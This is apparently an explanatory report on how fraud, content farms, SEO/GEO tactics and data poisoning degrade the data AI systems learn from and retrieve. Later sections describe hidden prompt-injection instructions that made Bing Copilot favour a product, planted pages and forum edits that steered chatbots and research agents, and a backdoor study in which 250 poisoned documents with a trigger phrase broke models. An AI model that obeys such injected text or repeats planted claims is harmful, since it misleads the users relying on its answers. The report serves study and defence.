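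The reporters first posed as a man in Spain. A contact with a Kenyan phone number asked for his personal details and began to open an Outlier account in his name. The contact used a residential proxy to appear to be in Spain. This kind of proxy routes traffic through an ordinary home's internet address and is harder to detect than a VPN. The reporters stopped when Outlier sent a verification message to the Spanish phone and asked for a photo ID. The contact claimed to prepare ten false accounts for work each day.

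The reporters then tried to buy an account from another member of these groups, who said the account paid $35 an hour. They sent him the $70 he asked for, and another $30 when he said they needed extra software. He then demanded $50 more and never handed over the account. Some people who advertise accounts are evidently scamming buyers, so the number of adverts is a poor guide to how many accounts are sold.

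In a second experiment, the reporters posed as a Romanian account owner offering a worker 40 per cent of the account's earnings. Six people from Kenya got in touch. One said a Canadian owner gave him half. Another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and he could not work out how it had identified them.

People using borrowed accounts can still produce good data. Someone who depends on the higher wage has a reason to do the work well, and the man with the Canadian account said that poor work gets accounts suspended. But the developer no longer knows who did the work, and may have paid for a native Spanish speaker or a trained chemist and got neither. Bans on whole countries, like those in Scale's memos, probably make the problem worse, because experienced workers there can continue only under someone else's name. Remotasks shut down its Kenyan business in March 2024, and AlgorithmWatch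 suggests that its many former workers there may explain why so many of the people offering to work were Kenyan.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly. It replied that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it investigates accounts flagged for suspicious activity and deactivates them where necessary. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier said the company had begun to ban significantly more people.

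### How many paid workers use AI?

Dismissals and bans don't show how common cheating is, because they count only the cheats who were caught. Researchers have tried to measure AI use directly, mostly among crowdworkers who answer surveys and do small writing tasks for academics. Of the 100 researchers with crowdsourcing experience in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 38 had collected written answers to train machine learning models.

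The best-known early estimate comes from *Crowd Workers Widely Use LLMs for Text Production*, published by Veselovsky and colleagues in 2023. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts, then used keystroke records and a classifier to estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. This task probably invites more AI use than most, because chatbots summarise well and the work doesn't require the worker's own opinions or experiences.

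A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), tested ways to discourage AI use, such as blocking copy and paste or showing the text as an image. These measures reduced estimated AI use but did not end it.

Other studies suggest that AI use varies greatly between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged participants as suspected AI users if they copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure represents four people, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had really used AI.

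The Mechanical Turk figure may not describe 41 separate people. About 41 per cent of participants there came from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, which may point to coordinated groups. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting for a new group on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5 per cent used AI. The block did not ensure careful answers, since 29.4 per cent gave useless ones, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

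In a survey of around 800 Prolific participants by Simone Zhang, Xu and Alvero, nearly a third said they had used a language model in some of their survey work, according to Stanford University's business school. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examines seven surveys and finds a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in those carried out after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, although this result depends on automated detection.

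The most direct evidence so far suggests that these figures greatly overstate how much AI text is in ordinary survey data. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories for an unrelated project. The researchers matched the times of these chats with records of 712,930 submissions the workers had made between December 2022 and February 2026, then used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had helped with a task.

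About 68 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a task at least once, but they had used it for only 1 per cent of submissions. Most of those who had used it did so rarely, and 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. The 1 per cent rate showed no detectable rise in more than three years, even though chatbots improved greatly over that time.

The true rate could be higher, because about three quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month, and the researchers did not see those chats. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week may turn to it more than the average worker does. Prolific is among the more reliable platforms, so the result can't be applied to Mechanical Turk.

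It also can't be assumed to apply to the contractors who work for AI developers. A survey about someone's shopping habits takes little effort to answer honestly, whereas Scale's experts had to write out specialised reasoning that some of them were not qualified to produce. Their work was more like Veselovsky and colleagues' summarising task, where AI use was far more common. Pay may also matter. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered a trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, to test how payments, bonuses and penalties affect AI use in online surveys. It is due to end in December 2026.

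### Fakes that nobody caught

Buyers seem to miss or ignore most AI use. Researchers on Prolific approved payment for 99.6 per cent of the submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified as AI-assisted, and for 99.7 per cent of the rest. The studies' rules were usually unknown, so many may have allowed AI. But in 60 cases the worker's chat with the AI showed that the instructions banned it, and the researchers paid for all 60.

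Buyers sometimes approve answers even when they have noticed that AI wrote them. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI-written answers, 13 took no action against the workers, and 6 kept such answers in their data without any special treatment. The other 56 researchers with crowdsourcing experience reported no AI-written answers, though some may not have looked. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60 per cent had noticed some, which suggests that practice at spotting AI text explains part of the difference.

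Nobody outside the AI companies can make the same comparison for contractors at Scale or Mercor, because it requires both the contractors' chat histories and their work records. The number of contractors fired for using AI doesn't reliably show how common the practice is, since a company that fires many may have a serious problem or may just check more carefully than its competitors.

It is even harder to say whether fake data has harmed a model. AI-written answers aren't always bad training material, and laboratories deliberately generate some of their own. A developer who unknowingly buys such answers overpays for something it could have made cheaply, and its model may also pick up another model's mistakes. Gibberish and false information are more clearly harmful, but their effect depends on how much of this material gets past later checks and how much good data the model is also trained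 on.

In a passage that ArnoldIT quotes, Inc. magazine asked whether unqualified workers had lowered the quality of Google's data. To find out, Google would have to identify the spam in Scale's data and test a model trained without it.

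## Does AI scraping pay content farms?

Content farms (sites or networks that publish cheap text in bulk) earn very little directly from scraping, because a crawler normally copies a web page without paying anyone. Scale AI, by contrast, paid its spammers for each answer. Farms make their money from advertisers, shops and people who want links.

### How a farm makes money

AutoBait is a network of more than 200 sites that look like independent lifestyle blogs and publish slide shows on subjects such as worrying moles. It is unusually well documented because its operators left their instructions to AI models in the sites' public code. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), who work for DoubleVerify, a company that sells advertisers protection from such sites, describe the instructions in *DV Exclusive*. The operators told a language model to put the most shocking slides first and to fill every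 paragraph with fear, anger, shock or relief.

Each slide costs 4 cents to make, and some articles have as many as 56 slides, which brings their cost to about $2.24. A slide can carry eight advertising banners, which change every few seconds, so a visitor who looks at ten such slides sees at least 80 banners. If the operator earns $1 for every thousand banners shown, that visitor brings in at least 8 cents, and 28 such visitors cover the cost of a 56-slide article.

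The operator also has to find those visitors. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that many AutoBait domains once belonged to legitimate sites whose owners let the registration lapse, and that they still attracted some traffic. One was tied to a financial blogger who had died. Other farms buy visitors through advertising. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes networks that advertise AI companions and send anyone who clicks to pages full of more adverts. The networks profit when the adverts on those pages earn more than the companion adverts cost. DoubleVerify estimates that one such network could make a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

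Many French farms rely on Google Discover, a news feed on Android phones and in Google's apps, for readers, and on Google's AdSense service for adverts. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist who tracks these farms, says their owners hope to earn thousands a day this way, and he believes at least two have become millionaires (Waugh, 2025, *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*). Farms also sell links to other sites, which want them because search engines treat links as a sign of importance. Some publish product reviews with affiliate links, which earn a commission when a reader clicks through and buys.

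### What crawlers contribute

A crawler doesn't look at adverts, buy products or pay for links. AutoBait's instructions were clearly meant to attract people, since a crawler would copy a dull slide show as readily as a shocking one. Most of the money that passes between farms and AI companies goes to the AI companies, because the farms pay for the models that produce their text and pictures.

Brown Brothers Media also suggests that content farms depend on human readers. The company bought struggling news sites, including *VegOut* and *Space Daily*, and filled them with AI-written articles under fake bylines. Most of its traffic seemed to come from Google. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that it stopped publishing in September 2026, after Futurism exposed it and Google appeared to act against it. Crawlers could still have copied new articles,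 but that evidently didn't give the company a reason to keep publishing them.

AI can still bring farms money through retrieval, because a chatbot that cites a farm's page may send it readers who see the adverts. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that French farms now try to rank in AI search as well as in Discover. But a farm would earn this income even if no developer trained a model on its pages.

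### How many farms are there?

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month. Software from Pangram Labs flags sites with a lot of AI-written text, and NewsGuard's analysts remove the false positives. A site counts as a content farm only if it hides its use of AI and looks like the work of human journalists. NewsGuard's public tracker, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, also requires strong evidence that nobody properly supervises what the site publishes.

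The human check should keep wrongly flagged sites off the list, but it can't add farms that NewsGuard hasn't found. Some sites on the list don't exist mainly to make money. NewsGuard links 358 of the listed sites, about one in eight, to a pro-Russian influence operation.

Manach knew of 70 French AI news sites in early 2024, more than 4,000 by July 2025 and more than 15,000 a year after that. His latest count is five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages, so either NewsGuard has missed most farms or Manach uses a much looser definition. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites he found.

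Deepsee.io, which helps advertisers avoid bad sites, has the longest list, and it covers more than news sites. By mid-2026 it had classified 221,194 domains as "AI slop", meaning low-quality machine-made content, up from 96,791 a year earlier. The three counts are better evidence that farms are multiplying than of how many there are. Even so, some of the growth may come from better searching, and NewsGuard and Deepsee both have a commercial interest in long lists.

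### How much of the web is AI-written?

Most AI-written pages probably aren't on content farms. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl batches released between 2019 and 2026, excluding pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which are hard to judge. It estimates that by August 2026 AI had written or edited text on about 24 per cent of these longer pages. An average batch has about 1.6 billion of them, so 24 per cent would be roughly 380 million.

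The researchers had to correct for large errors in their detectors. The main detector, a free model from Pangram Labs, wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text. It wrongly flagged 28.5 per cent of pages that mixed English with another language. In tests on material it had not been trained on, it caught only about 72.5 per cent of fully AI-written English texts and 36 per cent of those in other languages.

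With a single detector, the basic correction is:

*true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)*

If the detector flags 27 per cent of English pages, subtracting the false positives leaves 22.5, and dividing that by 68 gives a true share of about 33 per cent. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate model, with separate error rates for different kinds of page and a second detector for English, and also estimate about 33 per cent for English-only pages. Their estimate for pages without English is 17 per cent, but it is much less certain because they had no test data for the languages of more than half of those pages.

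Pew Research Center (2026) ran the same free detector on 490,000 English pages from the same archive, but got a much lower result. It found strong signs of AI authorship on only about 10 per cent of pages in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Pew did not correct this figure for AI-written pages the detector missed. At a detection rate of 72.5 per cent, that correction would raise it to no more than 14 per cent. The rest of the gap is probably because Visokay and colleagues also count pages that AI only edited.

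The two teams agree better on where the AI text is, and both find far more of it on .com sites than on university or government sites. Visokay and colleagues also find AI text on 27.5 per cent of pages in the group of sites that the fewest others link to, compared with 11.6 per cent in the most-linked group. Obscure sites include content farms, but also businesses such as a dog-walking service in Louisville, a French roofing contractor and a pizza restaurant.

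A rough calculation suggests that content farms supply a small share of the pages with AI text in Common Crawl. If each of Deepsee's 221,194 domains contributed 100 pages to a batch, they would supply 22 million, or about 6 per cent of the 380 million such pages. A typical obscure site contributes fewer than 30 pages, although farms publish more than most.

The AI share is higher among new pages. Pew found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure covers only the 10 to 15 per cent of pages with a publication date in their code, which are not a random sample. Visokay and colleagues summarise research by Graphite, which found that the AI share of new English articles rose sharply and then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. Their own study found that, over roughly the same period, the AI share of all pages was rising by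 8.1 percentage points a year, faster than before. Both findings can be true, because the AI share of the whole web keeps rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones.

### What if crawlers had to pay?

Content farms would have a new source of income if developers paid for the pages they crawl. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began a private test of a payment system called pay per crawl. A site's owner can let a crawler in free, block it or set a price for each request. A crawler that has not agreed to pay receives an error message with the price. Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched two months later, lets a site publish its terms in a form that crawlers can read. The site can ask for payment for each crawl or each time an AI answer uses the page.

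Payment per crawl would reward farms for quantity. Suppose a page of plain text costs a tenth of a cent to generate and the owner charges two tenths per crawl. One paid visit to each of a million pages would make a profit of $1,000, even if no human read them. The developer has to decide whether to pay before its crawler retrieves the text, much like the buyer of a Slack archive. A developer could protect itself by paying only sites it already trusts, but one that accepted any low enough price would encourage people to build farms just for crawlers.

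Payment per use is harder to exploit, because an unused page earns nothing. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* that NewsGuard's chatbot shares revenue with the publishers it cites. It answers only from about 12,000 sources that NewsGuard's journalists have rated as generally reliable, so a content farm would have to fool a human reviewer before it could earn anything. But an honest small site also earns nothing until somebody reviews it.

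### The lesson from music streaming

Music streaming is the closest test of what happens when many publishers share a pool of money. A streaming service typically sets aside part of its income and divides it among rights holders according to how often people play their tracks. Suppose the pool is $1 million and listeners play 100 million tracks. If a fraudster's bots add another million plays, the fraudster collects about $9,900. The service pays out the same total either way, so honest musicians bear the loss, and the service has less reason to look for fraud than if it were losing its own money.

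Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in October 2026 that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If AI tracks get 2 per cent of streams and 85 per cent of those are fraudulent, genuine plays of AI music make up 0.3 per cent of all streams. This share is low partly because Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations.

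The same would probably happen with text if developers paid for each use. Publishing more pages would not earn much by itself, so cheats would have to fake demand, for example by having bots ask a chatbot questions that only their pages answer. The developer would then need to detect fake questions as well as bad pages.

The comparison with music streaming doesn't work for payment per crawl, which is more like paying musicians for every upload, an expensive mistake when 90,000 AI tracks arrive each day. It doesn't work for training either. A streaming service can count how often people play a song, but a developer has no similar count of how often a model draws on a page it learned from, so there is no obvious way to divide a pool of payments.

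### Does AI text make models worse?

Content farms' text may still affect the models trained on it, even if crawlers pay nothing for it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known warning in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on the first one's output, and repeated this for several generations. Rare words and facts disappeared first, because a model's output contains fewer of them than its training data did. Later models also inherited earlier ones' mistakes and added their own. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

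This experiment replaced the human text at every step, which is not what happens on the web. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in each generation, the models got worse much more slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when each generation's output is added to the existing data and nothing is thrown away. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large as at the start. If the data accumulates, the error after *n* generations is at most the starting error multiplied by:

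*1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²*

This sum is about 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65, so the damage is limited however long the process continues. Real developers are closer to this second case, because they can keep old Common Crawl batches and books from before ChatGPT.

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob and colleagues analysed another simplified model and found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop it from improving as its training set grows. Experiments with actual language models are more encouraging. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues found that when the training set was large, models trained on one third AI-rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text could reach the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text brought no such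 gain.

Those researchers chose good web pages and had a model rewrite them carefully, whereas a content farm publishes whatever gets clicks. Visokay and colleagues estimate that a quarter of pages contain AI text, but the harm that text does also depends on its quality and on how much of it developers keep.

Specific false claims may be the more immediate risk from farms. Manach found French farms announcing that banknotes would cease to exist in October 2025 and that grandparents would no longer be able to give money to their grandchildren. Farms often paraphrase each other's articles, and removing duplicates may miss the reworded copies. Training data could then contain many versions of the same invented story that look like independent reports.

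## How do marketers and spammers game crawlers and chatbots?

A company that sells bicycle gear cables can try to influence chatbots through their training data or through the web searches they make while answering, known as retrieval. Search engine optimisation (SEO) firms, which shape pages and links so that search engines rank the pages higher, now offer help with both. Experiments show that influencing chatbots through retrieval can work, but there is hardly any evidence that doing so through training data does.

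### How Common Crawl chooses its pages

Common Crawl can copy only a small part of the web. Common Crawl put 2.16 billion pages into its October 2026 batch, and it chooses pages partly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely links connect a site to the rest of the web. One of its engineers, Nagel (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, explained that a site's rank on this measure determines how many of its pages the crawler samples. The score is a sum over all other sites:

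*harmonic centrality = sum of 1 ÷ (number of links on the shortest path from each other site)*

A site that links directly to the cable company adds 1 to the company's score, a site two links away adds a half, and a site with no path to it adds nothing.

Suppose the web has 100 million sites, and a famous cycling magazine is two links away from all of them. The magazine's score is 50 million. If it links to the cable company, the company is three links away from almost every site, so its score is about 33 million. If the company instead gets links from 10,000 spam sites that no other site links to, they add only 10,000 to its score. This is why Common Crawl considers harmonic centrality harder to game than PageRank, an older measure that spammers can inflate by building many pages that link to each other.

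A network of sites can still help a spammer who has one good link. Every site the cable company links to is about four links away from the rest of the web, and scores about 25 million. Extra sites are useful because Common Crawl limits how many addresses it takes from each site, as Nagel explains in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (2022). The crawler also combines its ranking with a random factor when it picks new addresses.

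Nagel (2017), in *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Aug/Sept/Oct 2017*, estimated that link spam clusters might account for at least half of the 5.1 billion host names in Common Crawl's map of the web. (One domain, such as example.com, can have many host names, such as shop.example.com.) The 300,000 spam domains he identified supplied only 56 million, or 1.6 per cent, of the 3.6 billion pages in that October's crawl.

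The crawler evidently skipped most of the spam, but it collected pages from 70,000 of the spam domains. It took about 800 pages from each, compared with about 140 from the average domain. Their links may have led the crawler to collect more pages, or they may just have had more pages to collect. Common Crawl said it would start to penalise these domains.

### Do extra links change what models say?

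Even if links get more of the cable company's pages into the archive, those pages still have to pass a developer's filters, and the model has to learn something from them that changes its answers. Many developers also run their own crawlers, which don't have to follow Common Crawl's ranking.

The case for the training route rests mostly on a correlation. Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia have some of the highest harmonic centrality scores, and chatbots cite them often. Common Crawl (2026) acknowledges that genuine authority is probably the main reason. High scores also don't always go with frequent citation. Googleapis.com and googletagmanager.com rank second and fifth because millions of sites load code from them, but they have no articles for a chatbot to cite.

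Those rankings come from *The Hidden Authority Signal* (Yesilyurt, 2026). Yesilyurt, an SEO consultant, built a free tool that shows the ranks of 18 million domains. He says it is unknown whether the ranks help predict a site's visibility in chatbots once other factors are accounted for, yet a closing note on the same page calls the rank "one of the cleaner predictors of AI citations". In BuzzStream's *What Does Common Crawl Mean for AI Citations?*, he advises using the ranks only for benchmarking.

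Marketing firms are less cautious. In *AI Visibility Starts at Crawl Time*, Libert (2026), co-founder of the marketing agency Fractl, promotes the idea that one link from a central site can do more than dozens from isolated ones. LLMrefs' *Common Crawl harmonic centrality is the new metric for AI optimization* describes the score as a measure of a brand's "offline visibility", meaning the information a model has about the brand before it searches.

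Common Crawl's *From SEO to AIO* (2025) urges businesses to get their content into training data. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) offers SEO workers a free guide with the slogan "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." That is an exaggeration, because a model can learn about a company from what other sites write about it. Burns works for Common Crawl and also does SEO for the software company Intuit.

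A proper test of whether links affect training would take pairs of similar sites, raise the link rank of one site in each pair, wait for developers to train new models, and then question those models with web search turned off. Links from well-known sites also help a page rank in ordinary search. Common Crawl cites preliminary research by the marketer Brie Moreau in which the top page on Google had a 46 to 48 per cent chance of being cited by an AI, compared with about 20 per cent for the tenth. A company that buys good links may therefore appear in more chatbot answers because of its search ranking, and without a proper test it could easily credit training instead.

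### Writing pages for chatbots

Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term generative engine optimisation (GEO) in 2023 for rewriting pages so that they feature more prominently in AI answers. They found that adding citations could increase the presence of a page in fifth place by up to 115 per cent, according to *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026).

Many GEO experiments give the model a fixed set of pages to read. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) criticises this design because it doesn't test whether a search would still find a page after it has been rewritten. A cable company could use such an experiment to learn how to make its page stand out among ten, but not how to get the page into those ten search results.

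Guerra and colleagues examined ChatGPT's search logs to see which of 15 page features predicted retrieval. The odds that ChatGPT retrieved a page were about twice as high if the page used accurate technical terms or included statistics, and lower if its prose was fluent. These correlations may not be causal. When the researchers published their own pages with and without the five most promising features, they detected no difference in retrieval. Only 10 of their 56 pages lacked the features, so they could rule out a doubling of the odds but not a smaller effect.

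### Making a chatbot prefer one product

Some sellers may prefer to instruct the chatbot directly. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, set up 50 pages for invented products and asked search chatbots to recommend one. On some pages, they hid an instruction to recommend only that page's product, in tiny white text that a human visitor would not see.

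Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot, normally recommended both of two similar invented cameras. When one camera's page included a hidden instruction, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already recommended the first camera in every answer, so the difference came from recommending its rival less often. In a test against real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, the attack raised the invented camera's recommendation rate from 34.0 to 59.4 per cent, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9 per cent.

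In most of these tests, the researchers told the chatbot to search their own site, so the results are weak evidence of how easily a real spammer could get it to read a page. But the researchers also succeeded with some general questions that named no site.

They then let four products compete and varied how many used the attack. The result was a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller did better by attacking, whatever the others did, but as more attacked, all four got fewer recommendations than if nobody had. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when several products used the attack at once.

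### Showing machines a different page

A site can also send crawlers different text than it shows people. Common Crawl's crawler sends its name with each request, and a server can use that name to choose which version to send. People visiting the cable company's site might see an ordinary shop while the crawler collects a page of invented test results. The same trick can work on programs that fetch pages for a chatbot's answers, if they also send their names.

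Anyone can find hidden white text in a page's code, but when a site sends crawlers a separate version of the page, visitors never receive it. A developer can look for this by having its crawler fetch the page again, identifying itself as an ordinary browser, and comparing the two copies. This requires an extra request and will turn up many innocent differences, such as prices in another currency.

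Sites can have legitimate reasons to write separate text for machines. Many, for example, have an llms.txt file, which describes the site for language models. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 of these files from its July 2026 batch and found that a plugin had produced two thirds of them. A few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to take control of a model that reads them.

### Tests on the chatbots of 2026

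In the best-known live test, described in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that had never happened. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims to people who asked.

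Others have done the same with worse intentions. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that coordinated groups got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. In TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), the scam-checking firm Ask Silver says it has found fake shopping sites in AI answers.

Germain chose a subject that no other page covered. Guerra and colleagues tested the same weakness more systematically by inventing 56 topics and publishing one page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. The planted page appeared in 31 per cent of 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source. Only 27 per cent of the answers that used a planted page included any warning about it.

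Where a page was hosted mattered more than how it was written. Pages on a domain more than six years old appeared in 56 per cent of answers. Pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google appeared in 29 per cent, and pages on new sites that they had not submitted never appeared. The old domain's advantage came from Gemini and Sonar Pro. ChatGPT used pages on the submitted new sites about as often as pages on the old domain.

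Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, posted on platforms that chatbots already cite, so they didn't need to build a site. Of the 22 platforms they tested, 15 made it fairly easy for a newcomer to open an account and post. Eight of ten chatbots cited their posts about an invented concept within seven days. After first citing the posts, chatbots repeated the invented details in 32 per cent of their answers.

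The results were much weaker when the researchers invented a single product and asked for buying advice, the kind of question a marketer cares about. Only three of the ten chatbots cited the researchers' posts within seven days. After first citing them, those three repeated the product's details in about 5 per cent of that week's answers. But in a second round with ten invented topics, including food and shops as well as products, nine of them got through, and 29 per cent of all answers repeated invented details.

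The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. In five matched comparisons, an article on a platform that chatbots often cite always appeared before the matching article on a platform they rarely cite. The best of the rarely cited platforms needed 20 posts to get noticed, and a self-hosted blog still had no citations a week after 40 posts. Germain's personal site did far better than that blog, perhaps because it was already established with search engines.

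All these experiments rely on a subject with little competition, but customers rarely ask about a gear cable they have never heard of. A marketer would prefer their product to appear when someone asks for the best cable. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this harder case with research agents, which run many searches and write a report. The agents often found the same few Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can add to, even when asked different questions on the same topic.

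The researchers therefore added a short recommendation to one such page. In one example, they put 12 words praising an invented Mexican restaurant into the search extract of a Reddit post about food in Austin, and the agent called the restaurant "highly recommended". When the search returned the altered extract, adding as few as 13 words to one page put the promoted name in 38 to 51 per cent of reports.

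The researchers altered the search results that three open research agents received and never posted anything on the real web. A real spammer would also need the site's moderators to leave the text alone. Even so, this is the best evidence that a small addition can affect answers to ordinary shopping questions.

### How developers and websites respond

Microsoft acknowledged the problems that Nestaas and colleagues reported in March 2024 and said it was building more protection. *E-GEO* (2025) tests rewriting methods on 13,746 shopping questions matched with Amazon listings, and it suggests that a simple defence can help. When the model's instructions included a short clause about flagging questionable content, openly manipulative listings did worse and automatic rewriting moved towards ordinary prose. Such a clause would discourage hidden instructions and wild boasts, but a false claim in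 a calm tone might still get through.

Zhang and colleagues found that removing everything written by ordinary users stopped their attack but made the agents' reports worse. Lighter checks did not reliably spot the planted text. The agents use forums because people there describe their own experience of cables and restaurants, so a developer can't block forums without losing much of what users want. After press coverage of the research, moderators of a medical supplements subreddit recognised that their forum was a target and changed how they police posts.

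Users can do little to protect themselves. In Guerra and colleagues' tests, asking sceptical questions made warnings more likely but did not clearly reduce how often the planted page appeared.

### Which route should a spammer choose?

As a test, Liu and colleagues paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had put 13 posts on five platforms, at about $1.08 each. An hour later, the Chinese chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. One purchase can't show how often such services succeed, but its price can be compared with the cost of getting content into training data.

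| | Training | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Many months, until the developer releases a new model | An hour to several days in the live tests |
| Cost | About $1 per document in the training set, in the earlier example of automated comments; unknown for links | About $1 per post in Liu and colleagues' purchase, with no guarantee of a citation |
| Feedback | Very little, since the spammer can't see the training set | Immediate, since anyone can ask the chatbot |
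| Persistence | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | As long as searches keep finding the page |
| Reversal | Difficult, because deleting the page does not change the model | Easier, because the developer can block the page or site |

Targeting retrieval may cost about the same per document as targeting training data, so the choice depends mostly on time and feedback. A spammer who promotes a gear cable through retrieval can check the chatbot's answers the next day and repeat whatever worked. Through training, the first results might not appear until after the cable has been discontinued. Vendors of generative engine optimization (GEO) also need to show clients results, and a screenshot of a chatbot's answer is enough for that.

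Planting content in training data is attractive mainly because the effect lasts, but that matters more to a government with a lasting political message than to most sellers. Chatbots that search the web can also keep citing planted pages after they are deleted. Liu and colleagues deleted all their posts after 11 days, and Doubao was still citing some of them when the experiment ended four days later. Marketers can usually leave their pages online anyway, and their bigger problem is competition from newer pages. Yesilyurt cites studies in which 40 to 60 per cent of the sources in AI answers changed each month.

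Retrieval is therefore the better choice for a commercial spammer, and it is mostly what the industry sells. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 GEO firms, at least ten of which offered to monitor chatbots' answers. Firms serving the English-language market had starting prices of $29 to $2,500 a month, and monthly fees suit a product whose effects fade. The survey included only firms that target AI search, so it can't show how many sell access to training data. But much of what marketers offer for the training route is free tools, guides and advice about links, which SEO firms were selling long before chatbots existed.

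Marketers who pay only to influence what chatbots retrieve may also affect training. Their posts stay on public platforms that crawlers visit, so a future model may learn from text written to rank in a single day's search results.

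## How few planted documents can change a model?

Marketers' posts on public platforms may reach training data, but a handful of posts among trillions of words might not affect the model. To find out how much planted text it takes to change a model, researchers add the text to the training data themselves. An attacker would usually have to publish more than the amounts they report, because not everything published reaches training.

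The dose depends largely on whether the attacker wants a backdoor or a changed belief. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. A changed belief needs no trigger. If a model learns that one brand of gear cable never stretches, anyone who asks about gear cables may get that answer. ("Belief" here means only that the model gives the answer consistently.)

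### Gibberish on command

The best-known experiment on backdoors is in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Half of the models learned from about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The rest learned from either half or twice that amount. The largest models all followed the rule of thumb and learned from 260 billion tokens.

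The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. They tested the models on ordinary text with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the continuations. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant that the text had clearly broken down. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not work.

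The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 per cent of the usual training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent, or one token in about 620,000, for a 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents worked on both.

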